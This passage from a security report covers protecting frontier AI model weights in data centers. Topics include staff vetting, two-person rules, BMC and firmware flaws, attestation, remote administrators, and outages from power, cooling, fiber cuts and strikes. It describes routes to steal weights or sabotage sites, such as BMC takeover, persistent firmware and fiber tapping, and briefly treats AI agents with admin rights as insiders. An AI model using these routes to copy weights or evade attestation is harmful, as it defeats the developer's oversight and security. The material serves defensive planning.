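At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and only staff at the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at the second-highest level, needs continuous supervision by someone from the top level. This slows repairs but lets the escort see what the visitor touches. A landlord's emergency key, such as Aligned Data Centers requires, would break these rules unless its holders had passed the same vetting or went in with someone who had.

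Vetting is stricter for staff with more access to the models. All staff fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and people at the top level accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, compared with every two years at Aligned.

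### Accelerators that do not rely on the host

Guards and escorts can fail, so Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerator to protect the weights even when an attacker has the hardware. They ask for tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext, including the computing cores and the accelerator's memory. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets. The protection has to begin at the factory, because someone who alters the chip during manufacturing could add a backdoor that bypasses the other protections.

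The accelerator must also control access to its own memory, so that the host cannot override those controls. It blocks the host's access before decrypting incoming data and encrypts any output before restoring that access. Accelerators check one another's identity directly, without relying on the host.

TEE.fail is a good argument for this design because an interposer on the host's memory would capture only ciphertext, and a forged attestation report from the host processor would not be enough to obtain the weights. Blackwell does not meet the requirement because it still relies on the host processor's TEE. Ascend-CC avoids that reliance but is only a research design.

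A developer could start on the rooms now. The standard draws on the US intelligence community's construction rules, which date from 2010. Specifications for shielding and mantraps also exist, and two-person rules are an established practice. The main gap in the hardware is a suitable accelerator. Chip makers have to include the necessary features before they finalize a design, and development takes years. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such chips will be available in time. They are also unsure whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms, as the draft allows, when the government normally accredits rooms of this kind.

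### The limits of private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest approximation of government clearances that a private company could feasibly manage, but they doubt it is strong enough. A company can check only the sources that the law opens to private employers. The attacker they have in mind may have spent decades gaining access to people and institutions, and could prepare a recruit to pass those checks. Companies may therefore need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. The draft also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether intensive monitoring of staff is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

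The two-person rule partly makes up for this. Suppose a site has 100 people at the top level, and each has a 1 percent chance of secretly working for an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that two people picked at random are both compromised is then 1 in 10,000. But the chance that the site has at least two such people is about 26 percent, and they would try to get onto the same shift. US government guidance recommends rotating the pairs for this reason. Rotation works better if neither the staff nor their supervisors can predict or arrange the pairings.

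## Management networks, administrators and firmware

A two-person rule controls what happens inside the server hall, but administrators do most of their work remotely. Through the management plane, they can restart a server, boot it into a different operating system or replace its firmware without passing a guard. Anyone who takes over an administrator's account can do the same.

### From the administrator's console to the host

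A management console is a workstation or web page from which one administrator may manage thousands of servers. Its commands travel to the baseboard management controller (BMC) in each server over a management network, which ideally carries no other traffic. Engineers call this out-of-band management because it still works when the server's operating system and main network connection do not. The BMC controls how the server boots, which determines what software runs on it.

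| Step | Control gained | Weights and keys | Power to disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's console | Whatever the account may do, often on many servers at once | Within reach if the account can read the weights or use the keys | Can stop every server the account manages |
| Management network | A connection to the BMCs | Out of reach | Little, unless a BMC has a flaw or a weak password |
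| BMC | Power, screen, keyboard, virtual drives and firmware updates | Not directly within reach | Can switch off or damage the server |
| Boot process | The choice of operating system and the code that runs before it | Within reach if the host gets keys without attestation | Can prevent the server from starting |
| Host operating system | Every program and file on the server | Within reach if the host handles them in plaintext | Can stop or alter the computing work |

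*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) lists what a single BMC login gives access to: the server's keyboard, screen and mouse, its power, its firmware updates, and a virtual USB drive from which the server can boot. An intruder with that login has about as much control as a technician standing at the machine with a portable drive, and may be on another continent, though they can't physically remove anything from the building.

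This does not reveal the weights immediately. The operating system still requires a password, and restarting the server to bypass it erases any weights and keys in memory. If the operator encrypts its disks, an intruder who then boots their own operating system can read only ciphertext. The intruder can decrypt the weights if someone left the key on the same disk, or if the key-management server identifies machines by something easy to imitate, such as a network address. A key-management server that requires attestation would not release the key to the intruder's operating system.

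A more patient intruder would leave the developer's operating system in place and change the code that runs before it. On most servers this is Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) firmware, which prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson note that malicious UEFI code survives when the operator wipes the operating system or replaces the drives, and that attackers can plant it after taking over a BMC. The altered firmware could copy the weights from memory once the host loads them, unless confidential computing blocks its access.

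Attackers can also go from the host to the BMC. Many servers have an internal channel through which the operating system sends commands to its own BMC. This channel requires no separate credentials, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, so anyone with full control of the host can use it. This is a particular problem for developers who rent "bare metal" (whole physical servers), because the previous customer had full control of the same machine. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated that malicious BMC firmware could remain on a rented server and affect the next customer, according to its blog post *A Historic First*.

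### Flaws in BMCs

The best-documented case of attackers exploiting a BMC flaw involves CVE-2024-54085, in the MegaRAC software that the US company AMI supplies to server makers. The flaw lets an attacker who can reach the BMC over the network become its administrator without a password. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The Stack listed Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and several others among the makers of affected servers.

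AMI's flaw became public on March 11, 2025. On June 25, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Eclypsium called it the first BMC flaw on the list. Federal agencies had until July 16 to fix it or stop using the product. CISA did not name the attackers or victims, so the listing is good evidence that someone used the flaw, but not that they used it to steal model weights.

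Supermicro servers are common in AI data centers. Their BMCs are supposed to accept only firmware that Supermicro has signed, but researchers at the security company Binarly found a way to make them accept altered firmware. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Supermicro disclosed the first flaw in January 2025 and fixed it, but Binarly bypassed both that fix and the next one. The patches of January 2026 worked.

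To exploit these flaws, an attacker needs administrator access to the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing the altered firmware. This is why OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-12006* (2026) gives one of the last two flaws a more moderate severity score of 7.2. The entry recorded no exploitation in January 2026. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, a successful attack leaves the BMC compromised even after a restart and gives the attacker access to the host through it. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists another Supermicro flaw, from June 2026, that also requires administrator privileges to exploit and can permanently compromise the controller.

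Requiring administrator access gives limited protection, because many BMCs have passwords that are easy to recover. Administrators commonly reach BMCs through the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) protocol. Under the login procedure in IPMI 2.0, which dates from 2004, a BMC may send out a value derived from the password before anyone logs in. An attacker can then test guesses against that value on their own computer without causing any failed logins. The security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that answered IPMI requests from the public internet, and 24,650 of them disclosed such a value, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Lava judged that it could recover about a third of the passwords using public word lists or knowledge of the factory password formats.

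Factory passwords offer less protection than their length suggests. In Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), Lava estimated that eight graphics processors could try every possible Supermicro factory password in an hour. A similar machine needed 32 seconds for HPE's. Lava tested two current servers at a US company that rents out AI hardware and recovered both passwords. It then stopped and informed the company, which closed the exposure.

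Moore's research, presented in August 2026, covered far more flaws, with 123 in products from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. Network World reported that the new flaws raised the share of BMCs that an attacker could enter without cracking a password. The share rose from about 8 percent to 21 percent for internet-facing BMCs, and from about 12 percent to roughly one in three for those on internal networks. The internal figures come from customers of Moore's company, runZero, and may not be typical of frontier AI developers, but they suggest that a company can own all its servers and still have these gaps.

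### What patching and isolation achieve

Patching a known flaw may not remove an intruder who has already altered the firmware, so operators need a trustworthy way to check or rewrite the BMC's firmware after a suspected intrusion. Patching thousands of servers also takes planning. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that some machines may need an intermediate version before they can take the fix for the signature flaws. No patch can fix the IPMI password weakness, because it is part of the protocol. Operators can use long, random passwords, or turn IPMI off and use Redfish, the newer standard for managing servers. Redfish is the better choice, but it also needs patching, because AMI's flaw was in a Redfish interface.

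Isolation limits who can attack a BMC. The operator connects BMCs to a separate network with no route to the internet, and lets only a few consoles reach it. Each BMC should have its own network port, but on many servers it shares one with the host. If such a server loses its settings, the BMC may connect to whatever network the host uses. Moore told Network World that this kind of mistake explains many of the BMCs on the public internet.

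A shared management network still lets an intruder move from one BMC to the next. TechSpot reports that Moore therefore recommends isolating every BMC from the others and blocking the host's access to it. The operator should also keep power and cooling controls off this network. These measures don't stop an attacker who takes over an approved console, because the consoles need access to the BMCs.

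### Who writes and signs firmware

Manufacturers sign firmware with a private key. The device holds the matching public key and uses it to check that the firmware came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since. A typical AI server contains firmware from several companies.

| Component | Who usually writes the firmware | Who usually signs it | What malicious firmware could reach |
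|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | A specialist such as AMI or ATEN, or the open-source OpenBMC project, with changes by the server maker | The server maker | Power, the boot process and the host's firmware |
| Motherboard | The server maker or a specialist, often starting from shared open-source code | The server maker | Anything the host handles in plaintext |
| Network card or switch | Its manufacturer | Its manufacturer | Traffic, as plaintext if the sender did not encrypt it, and for a card sometimes the host's memory |
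| Accelerator | The chip's designer | The chip's designer | The plaintext weights |

The company that signs the firmware may not have written much of it. In 2024, Binarly traced one flaw from an open-source package into BMC software and from there into servers from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Slashdot's *Hackable Intel and Lenovo Hardware That Went Undetected For 5 Years* reports that some of these servers will never get a fix. OpenBMC now creates a similar dependency on a larger scale. Network World lists Supermicro, Nvidia, Intel and Google among OpenBMC's users. One of the flaws Moore reported let an attacker log in to OpenBMC as any user. todb (2026) classed the OpenBMC flaws as critical in *Lights Out*, a September post for runZero.

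Many manufacturers build their motherboard firmware on an open-source project called EDK II. In October 2026, Root.cz's *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* reported a 16-year-old flaw in EDK II with a severity score of 9.5. The flaw affects machines that load their operating system over a network, as many data center servers do. An attacker on a nearby part of the network may be able to run code before the operating system starts, or may only be able to interrupt startup. Servers that start from their own disks, with network startup disabled, are not at risk from this flaw.

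### What secure boot and attestation prove

Secure boot checks signatures each time a machine starts. It begins with a hardware root of trust, a small component whose code nobody can change after manufacture. This component checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If everything works, the owner knows that someone with an accepted key signed every piece.

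Attestation is more specific than a signature check because it identifies the exact version of each piece of software. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a measurement of each piece, a short number that changes if the software changes at all. The signed report lists these measurements, so the key-management server can compare them with those of the versions the developer has approved. A machine with validly signed firmware can therefore still fail attestation if the developer has not approved that version.

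This difference matters most when an attacker has compromised the company that signs the firmware:

| What the attacker has | Secure boot | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware without a valid signature | Blocks it, unless the check has a flaw | Reveals an unapproved version |
| An old, signed version with a known flaw | Allows it, unless the device blocks old versions | Reveals the old version |
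| The manufacturer's signing key | Allows whatever the attacker signs | Reveals an unapproved version |
| Control of the manufacturer's official release | Allows it | Reports the version the developer approved |

An attacker who controls the official release defeats both checks. The developer normally gets the expected measurement from the manufacturer, so an accurate measurement of the malicious firmware will match it. Independent builds could expose the change, but they require the source code, which manufacturers often keep secret.

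Flaws in how the checks are implemented can let altered firmware through even when no signer is compromised. Ivanov got altered code to run on a Supermicro BMC whether or not the board's root-of-trust feature was on. He confirmed that the January 2026 fixes stopped this, but had two remaining concerns. Supermicro still used the same signing key, although other checks now prevented a return to the old versions. On one board, the new checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of a more protected area, so an attacker with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

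Attestation also depends on what the hardware measures. If a report covers the host's firmware but not the BMC or the network card, the developer cannot use it to check those two. The hardware's attestation key must also stay secret, but Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel processor.

Thiergart and colleagues also require the developer to test and sign all code before it runs inside the Weight Enclave. This lets the developer decide what runs there, but also makes the developer's signing process a target. An attacker who gets malicious code signed could run it there without exploiting a flaw in a BMC.

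### Remote administrators and Microsoft's "digital escorts"

An operator's administrators have legitimate access that an intruder would have to steal, and they use it to install updates, restart failed machines and investigate errors, often from another city or country. Confidential computing offers little protection against the developer's own administrators if they control the key-management server or approve the code that runs inside the protected area.

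Developers can give administrators less power. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to all its weights, so a developer can offer interfaces that let people use the model without copying it. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to authorize critical operations on protected models. A second authorizer helps only if that person understands what the first is doing, as Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department illustrates.

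The US Department of Defense allows only US citizens with security clearances to handle its most sensitive data. Microsoft also had engineers in China working on its cloud services, so it used "digital escorts" to meet this requirement. These were US citizens with clearances who supervised the foreign engineers and passed their fixes on to the department's systems. A July 2025 ProPublica investigation found that the escorts often lacked the technical expertise to check the engineers' work.

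Microsoft had started using escorts about a decade earlier, and Pentagon officials under three administrations did not notice, according to ProPublica. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers to support the Defense Department's cloud services (Nextgov, *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems*, 2025). Microsoft declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over or whether it would keep using escorts. It also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a separate service. In September, the department banned its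 cloud suppliers from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

Although the case is about government data, a data center that holds model weights would have the same weakness. A clearance is evidence that the escort is loyal, but it does not help the escort recognize a harmful command from somebody else. An escort in a server hall can see a technician pull out a drive, but may miss a malicious change to a long script. The department's new records should help investigators find out who made such a change, though the weights may be gone by then. Reviewing commands before they run is more valuable, particularly if the operator permits only scripts that a qualified colleague has already tested.

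Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as "insiders", so an AI agent with administrative rights belongs in the same class as a human administrator.

### Sabotage through the same access

An attacker can use the same features of the management plane to steal weights or to sabotage the site. CVEfeed's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Authentication Bypass by Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the public description of AMI's flaw, which lists loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as possible results. A site can therefore depend on its BMCs, firmware suppliers and administrators for all three at once. If its accelerators protect the weights from the host, the site may depend on a BMC only for availability, but that dependency will still be serious.

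Switching servers off is the simplest attack. Eclypsium warns that an intruder could also make them restart endlessly until administrators intervene in person, or permanently damage them by raising their voltage. It adds that an attacker might spread from one BMC to thousands of servers. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and its worst case assumes a poorly segmented management network. But sabotage through BMCs has already happened on a smaller scale. Help Net Security mentions iLOBleed, malware that infects the firmware of HPE's BMCs and that earlier research linked to destructive attacks on servers.

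According to Guo and Tomlinson, the failure of a single server can set off a cascade that halts a training run lasting several weeks, so a saboteur may not need to attack thousands of machines. Checkpoints limit how much work the developer loses, but an attacker who keeps crashing different servers could still delay the run considerably.

Corrupting results is harder but may do more damage, because the operator doesn't know to stop the run. Some processors and accelerators leave the factory with defects that occasionally make them calculate wrongly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. An attacker who controls the firmware could try to cause similar errors and let the operator blame faulty chips. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attack on the memory of graphics processors substantially reduced a model's accuracy. Google looks for accidental corruption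 with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. Repeating a calculation on a second machine would expose many deliberate errors too, but not if both machines run the same malicious firmware.

A server that fails attestation gets no keys, so it can't do its work until someone repairs it. An attacker who only wants an outage can exploit this by altering the firmware on as many servers as possible so that they fail the developer's own attestation checks.

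## Power, cooling and fiber failures as causes of outage and sabotage

A saboteur can stop a data center by cutting off its electricity, cooling or network connections. Accidents cause such outages far more often. A bad failure can keep thousands of accelerators idle for months.

### From a voltage dip to an empty fuel tank

Many grid failures start with a short circuit on a power line. The voltage drops across the surrounding area until automatic switches disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Computers can crash even in that time, so data centers put an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between them and the grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the common UPS designs in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Some switch the servers to batteries, either in a large bank or in each rack.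 Others use a spinning flywheel, which keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine starts.

The times below are rough values, since designs vary.

| Stage | What powers the servers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage dip | Batteries or a flywheel | Under a tenth of a second |
| Generators starting up | Batteries or a flywheel | Ten seconds to a minute, with batteries that last a few minutes |
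| Longer outage | Generators, using fuel stored at the site | One to three days |
| Outage that outlasts the stored fuel | Generators, using new deliveries | As long as trucks keep arriving |

Diesel generators produce roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter. A 100 MW site would burn about 25,000 liters an hour, or 1.2 million liters in two days. An operator may back up only storage, cooling and networks, and let training stop. On-site gas turbines can run for months without truck deliveries, but only while the pipeline supplies gas.

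Data centers sometimes disconnect from the grid even though it could still supply them. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Automatic switches at both ends of the line tried repeatedly to restore it, which led to six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds. Many of the area's data centers had controls that count dips and switch to backup power after about three in one minute. The data centers then stay on backup until someone reconnects them to the grid by hand.

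In one event, data centers dropped about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, and most of it did not return for hours. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate connections that dropped between 2 and 85 MW each. NERC found that the utility had disconnected none of them. The data centers had protected their own computers, so the event was mainly a problem for the grid, where losing that much demand raises voltage and frequency. A second event in Virginia involved 1.8 GW in February 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

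The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reported that about 3,800 MW of load moved to backup power after a single line fault. Wharton works for PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Dominion, the local utility, has preliminarily attributed the fault to badly tightened bolts that let a connection overheat. The loss of the first 2,970 MW raised the grid's voltage, and another 1,099 MW left the grid about a minute later. The customers returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

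In this case, some data centers disconnected to protect themselves and apparently drove others off the grid too. NERC plans to file its first standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026, but Wharton does not expect minimum rules for staying connected through a voltage dip until 2027. A saboteur could cause a similar fault on purpose. Backup power should still keep the servers running, as long as it works at every site at once.

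### Grid connection as a permission

A large data center needs approval before it can draw power from the grid. The grid operator first studies whether the region's lines and power plants can serve it. The operator may delay the connection or attach conditions, such as curtailment (orders to use less power when supplies are short).

Texas wrote such a condition into Senate Bill 6, its 2025 law on large loads. Before a utility connects a new customer of 75 MW or more, the utility must have a way to curtail that customer when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts. A developer in Texas therefore has to plan for curtailment even if its contract and equipment have no problems.

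Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, was preparing to study large connection requests in batches. On August 3, 2026, shortly before the first study, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data center connections until regulators had audited every project, and ERCOT postponed the study. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that applicants must disclose their financing, owners, and power and water use.

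Applicants had requested 474 GW of grid connections in Texas, about 90 percent of it for data centers, while the state's record demand was 91 GW, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Many of these projects will probably never be built, but serious developers had to wait too. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) reports that most applicants had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24. For a 1 GW site, that was $50 million, due ten days before the pause.

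As of late August, ERCOT hoped to finish the Texas governor’s data center audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). An earlier survey gives some reason to doubt that it will. Regulators asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*).

The pause threatens expansion plans more than computing that is already running. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), the order may not apply to sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT's grid.

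### When the coolant stops moving

Backup power for the servers is of little use if the cooling fails. A rack that draws 120 kW produces 120,000 joules of heat every second, and it takes about 209,000 joules to warm 50 liters of water by 1 °C. If the flow stops and the water in the rack absorbs all the heat evenly, it warms by 0.57 °C a second:

120,000 ÷ 209,000 ≈ 0.57 °C per second

At that rate, the water warms by 20 °C in about 35 seconds. The rack's metal would absorb some of the heat and slow the warming. But water that isn't flowing heats unevenly, so the water next to the chips would heat much faster than the average rate. Chips slow down or shut down when they overheat, which usually saves the hardware but interrupts the work.

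The pumps therefore need battery power, as the servers do. Chillers use much more electricity than pumps and can take several minutes to restart after a voltage dip, so some sites keep a tank of cold water to cool the servers until the chillers restart. If the water is allowed to warm by 10 °C, each 120 kW rack needs about 172 liters for every minute without chillers, or 860 liters for five minutes.

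A cooling failure can also develop slowly enough for people to intervene. In November 2025, cooling failed at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, that serves CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne, which runs the site, said staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*. This overloaded the cooling system.

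Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025), citing a confidential analysis, reported that CyrusOne first told its clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27. CME announced that it had halted trading at 9:41 p.m. Eastern, more than 16 hours later (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The halt lasted over 10 hours. CME had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because the available information suggested a short outage, a person familiar with the matter told Insurance Journal (2025). The decision may have been reasonable at the time, but it left a working backup unused while trading stopped around the world.

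### What an interruption costs a training run

When a training run stops, the developer loses the work since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an interruption at a random moment destroys 15 minutes of work on average. A 20-minute restart brings the average loss to 35 minutes, or about 58,000 accelerator-hours on 100,000 accelerators.

If the site stays down, the length of the outage soon matters much more than the lost work. The costs below assume $2 per accelerator-hour.

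| Time out of service, before restarting | Accelerator-hours lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A moment | 58,000 | About $117,000 |
| 10 hours | 1.06 million | About $2.1 million |
| 95 days | 228 million | About $456 million |

These cost estimates leave out damaged equipment and the value of releasing a model on time, which could be far greater. They also assume that the accelerators cannot be used for other work and that the developer cannot rent others.

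A company with 100,000 accelerators loses little from one brief interruption, but an interruption every four hours would waste about 15 percent of its computing time. The developer could save checkpoints more often, but each save also takes time. If a save takes *s* minutes and interruptions come every *M* minutes on average, saving roughly every √(2*sM*) minutes wastes the least time. With one-minute saves and an interruption every eight hours, that is about every 31 minutes.

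If a saboteur causes an interruption every two hours, the best interval between saves falls to about 15 minutes. But the 20-minute restarts alone waste a sixth of the computing time no matter how often the developer saves, so shortening them would help more.

Planned curtailment does less harm than a sudden failure. If the grid operator gives enough warning, the developer can save a checkpoint just before the power goes off. It then loses only the time spent without power and restarting.

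### Fiber cuts

Construction crews and ships' anchors cut fiber cables by accident, and a saboteur can cut them on purpose. Repair crews have to find the break and rejoin the fibers, which commonly takes hours on land but can take weeks at sea. A cut stops traffic but does not expose its contents, which an attacker could copy without interrupting service by tapping the cable.

The damage from a fiber failure depends on what the site is doing. A training run inside one building can continue if it does not need outside data, and the developer can collect the results later. A site that answers users' requests cannot serve them if all its fiber routes fail. When training is spread across several sites and the link between them fails, each site may have to wait for updates from the others, even though all of them have power and cooling.

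A second fiber route helps only if it has enough spare capacity. Two cables that each normally run at 60 percent of capacity cannot replace each other, since the surviving cable would have to carry 120 percent. The routes also need to be physically separate. Two carriers may sell cables that run through the same duct or over the same bridge, where one excavator can cut both. A developer that signs contracts with two carriers should therefore also ask for maps of their routes.

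Carriers' buildings are another weak point, because many cables meet there. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021) lists a suicide bombing near an AT&T facility in the United States in late 2020 as a physical attack on network infrastructure. A developer with two cables into its building could still lose both connections if the cables pass through the same carrier building.

### The Daejeon fire and the Gulf strikes

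Restoring power, cooling or a cable gets a site running again only if its computers still work. Two recent events destroyed equipment and data as well.

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at South Korea's national data center in Daejeon while workers were moving it. The fire burned for almost 22 hours, according to ESS News' *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’*. It disabled 709 government systems, and restoring them all took 95 days. Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구* reported that the workers had not properly cut the power, and that police referred 19 people, including the head of the agency that runs the center, to prosecutors for negligence.

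State auditors later found that the original contractor had hired another company, which passed the job to two unlicensed firms, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The center knew that outsiders would do the work but did not check their licenses. The auditors put the damage, including social costs, at 351.1 billion won (about $261 million), almost six times the center's own estimate.

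Better backups would have limited the damage from the fire. 김 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, reported that auditors found poor backup and recovery to be among several management failures that worsened the damage. The government lost 858 terabytes of officials' files that had no backup, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. A frontier model's weights take up only a few terabytes, so a developer can easily keep an encrypted copy elsewhere, but replacing accelerators burned in a fire would be much harder.

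South Korea now plans to run its 76 most important systems at two data centers at the same time so that it can restore them within an hour, Yonhap's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reported in October 2026.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires did further damage. The research and advisory firm Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

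AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or a local power cut should affect only one. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that they are within 100 kilometers of each other, which does not stop a drone campaign from hitting more than one. Iranian strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE on the same day. In April, the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline.

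In September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then, some using backups (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS leaves remote backups to its customers, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A customer with copies in several zones of one region might have thought that was enough.

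### Accident, coercion or sabotage

The reports on the Virginia, CME, Daejeon and Gulf events describe lost power, service or data, but none describes anyone obtaining data. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, came closest when he said of the Gulf events that some contractor data "may have been impacted", but this could mean only that its owners could not use it. These reports support treating power and cooling mainly as availability dependencies, although the people who investigated the events were mostly looking for the cause of an outage and might have missed a theft.

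The cause of an outage matters for planning because backups work much better against accidents than against sabotage. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of being down at any moment, and the zones fail independently. The chance that at least two are down together is only about 0.03 percent. This calculation doesn't apply to sabotage, because an attacker who can hit one zone may be able to hit two at once.

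The organizations that investigated the Virginia, CME and Daejeon events concluded that they were accidents. Sabotage used to be very rare. In 2021, Ascierto and Traver wrote that Uptime Institute had recorded no outages caused by sabotage in 27 years of collecting incident reports. They conceded that unauthorized actions might have caused some of the many incidents attributed to human error. A loose bolt or an undrained cooling tower looks the same whether someone was careless or malicious.

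Coercion uses a threat of harm, or control over something a developer needs, to change what the developer does. Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia in spring 2026, accusing them of contributing to attacks on Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Such a threat can delay a project without damaging anything. The same article reported that OpenAI still had not signed a lease at a planned 5 GW complex in the UAE, but did not establish that the threats were the reason.

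The Texas pause shows how much influence a government gains from being able to refuse a grid connection, since developers had to disclose their owners and finances to keep their projects going. A state may lawfully regulate its grid, and Texas did not threaten to damage anything, but a hostile government could use the same power to demand something more harmful, such as access to the data center.

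### How cheaply an attacker could disable an AI site

Some analysts argue that AI data centers are unusually attractive targets. Hindustan Times points out that they are much larger than the cloud facilities struck in the Gulf, and therefore easier to hit, and that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. At that price, OpenAI's planned share of the UAE complex, 1 GW of 5 GW, would cost at least $50 billion, vastly more than a drone.

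The comparison exaggerates what one drone can destroy, since most of the $50 billion is in servers spread across many halls. It also leaves out the cost of planning the attack and the risk of retaliation. But an attacker can make the servers useless without destroying them, because they all depend on a small amount of shared power and cooling equipment that is worth far less than they are.

Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take years. A utility may have a spare, but one made for another site may have the wrong voltage or be too difficult to move. More than six months after the strikes in the Gulf, AWS had restored only five services at each of its damaged Abu Dhabi and Bahrain sites, while over 130 remained disrupted at one and 140 at the other. Claims that an attacker could cheaply disable a single large site for months are therefore plausible.

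They are less convincing for a company with several large sites in different regions. If it has spare accelerators at another site, it can load an encrypted copy of the weights there within hours and continue serving users. A large training run is harder to move, because few other sites can hold it and those are probably busy. The developer may have to choose between delaying the new model and taking computing away from its customers.

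Ascierto and Traver warn that spreading work across sites can also spread corrupted data from one site to the others, so a saboteur who alters a checkpoint might damage every copy. Keeping older copies that nobody can overwrite would limit the damage.

UAE officials have considered building data centers underground and placing drone defenses near them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that the US government should designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would bring shared threat information and common protection standards. These measures could help a developer prepare for an attack, but they would not shorten the wait for a transformer unless someone also paid for spares in advance.

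## How carriers, utilities and cooling suppliers can become routes to the weights

Fiber, power lines and cooling controls connect a data center's computers to the outside world, and an attacker may be able to use those connections to copy data or break in. A cut cable or a blackout does not by itself give anyone the weights, but it can weaken the site's usual security for a few hours.

### Tapping the fiber between sites

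Weights travel between buildings when a developer sends a new model to the sites that will run it, makes a remote backup, or trains one model at several sites. Anyone who can reach the fiber can divert a little of the light and record the data it carries. That might be a carrier's employee, an intruder in one of the carrier's buildings, or a government that can give the carrier orders. A bandwidth cap doesn't prevent this, because the tap copies data the developer is already sending. If the weights cross the link unencrypted, the attacker can copy all of them from a single transfer.

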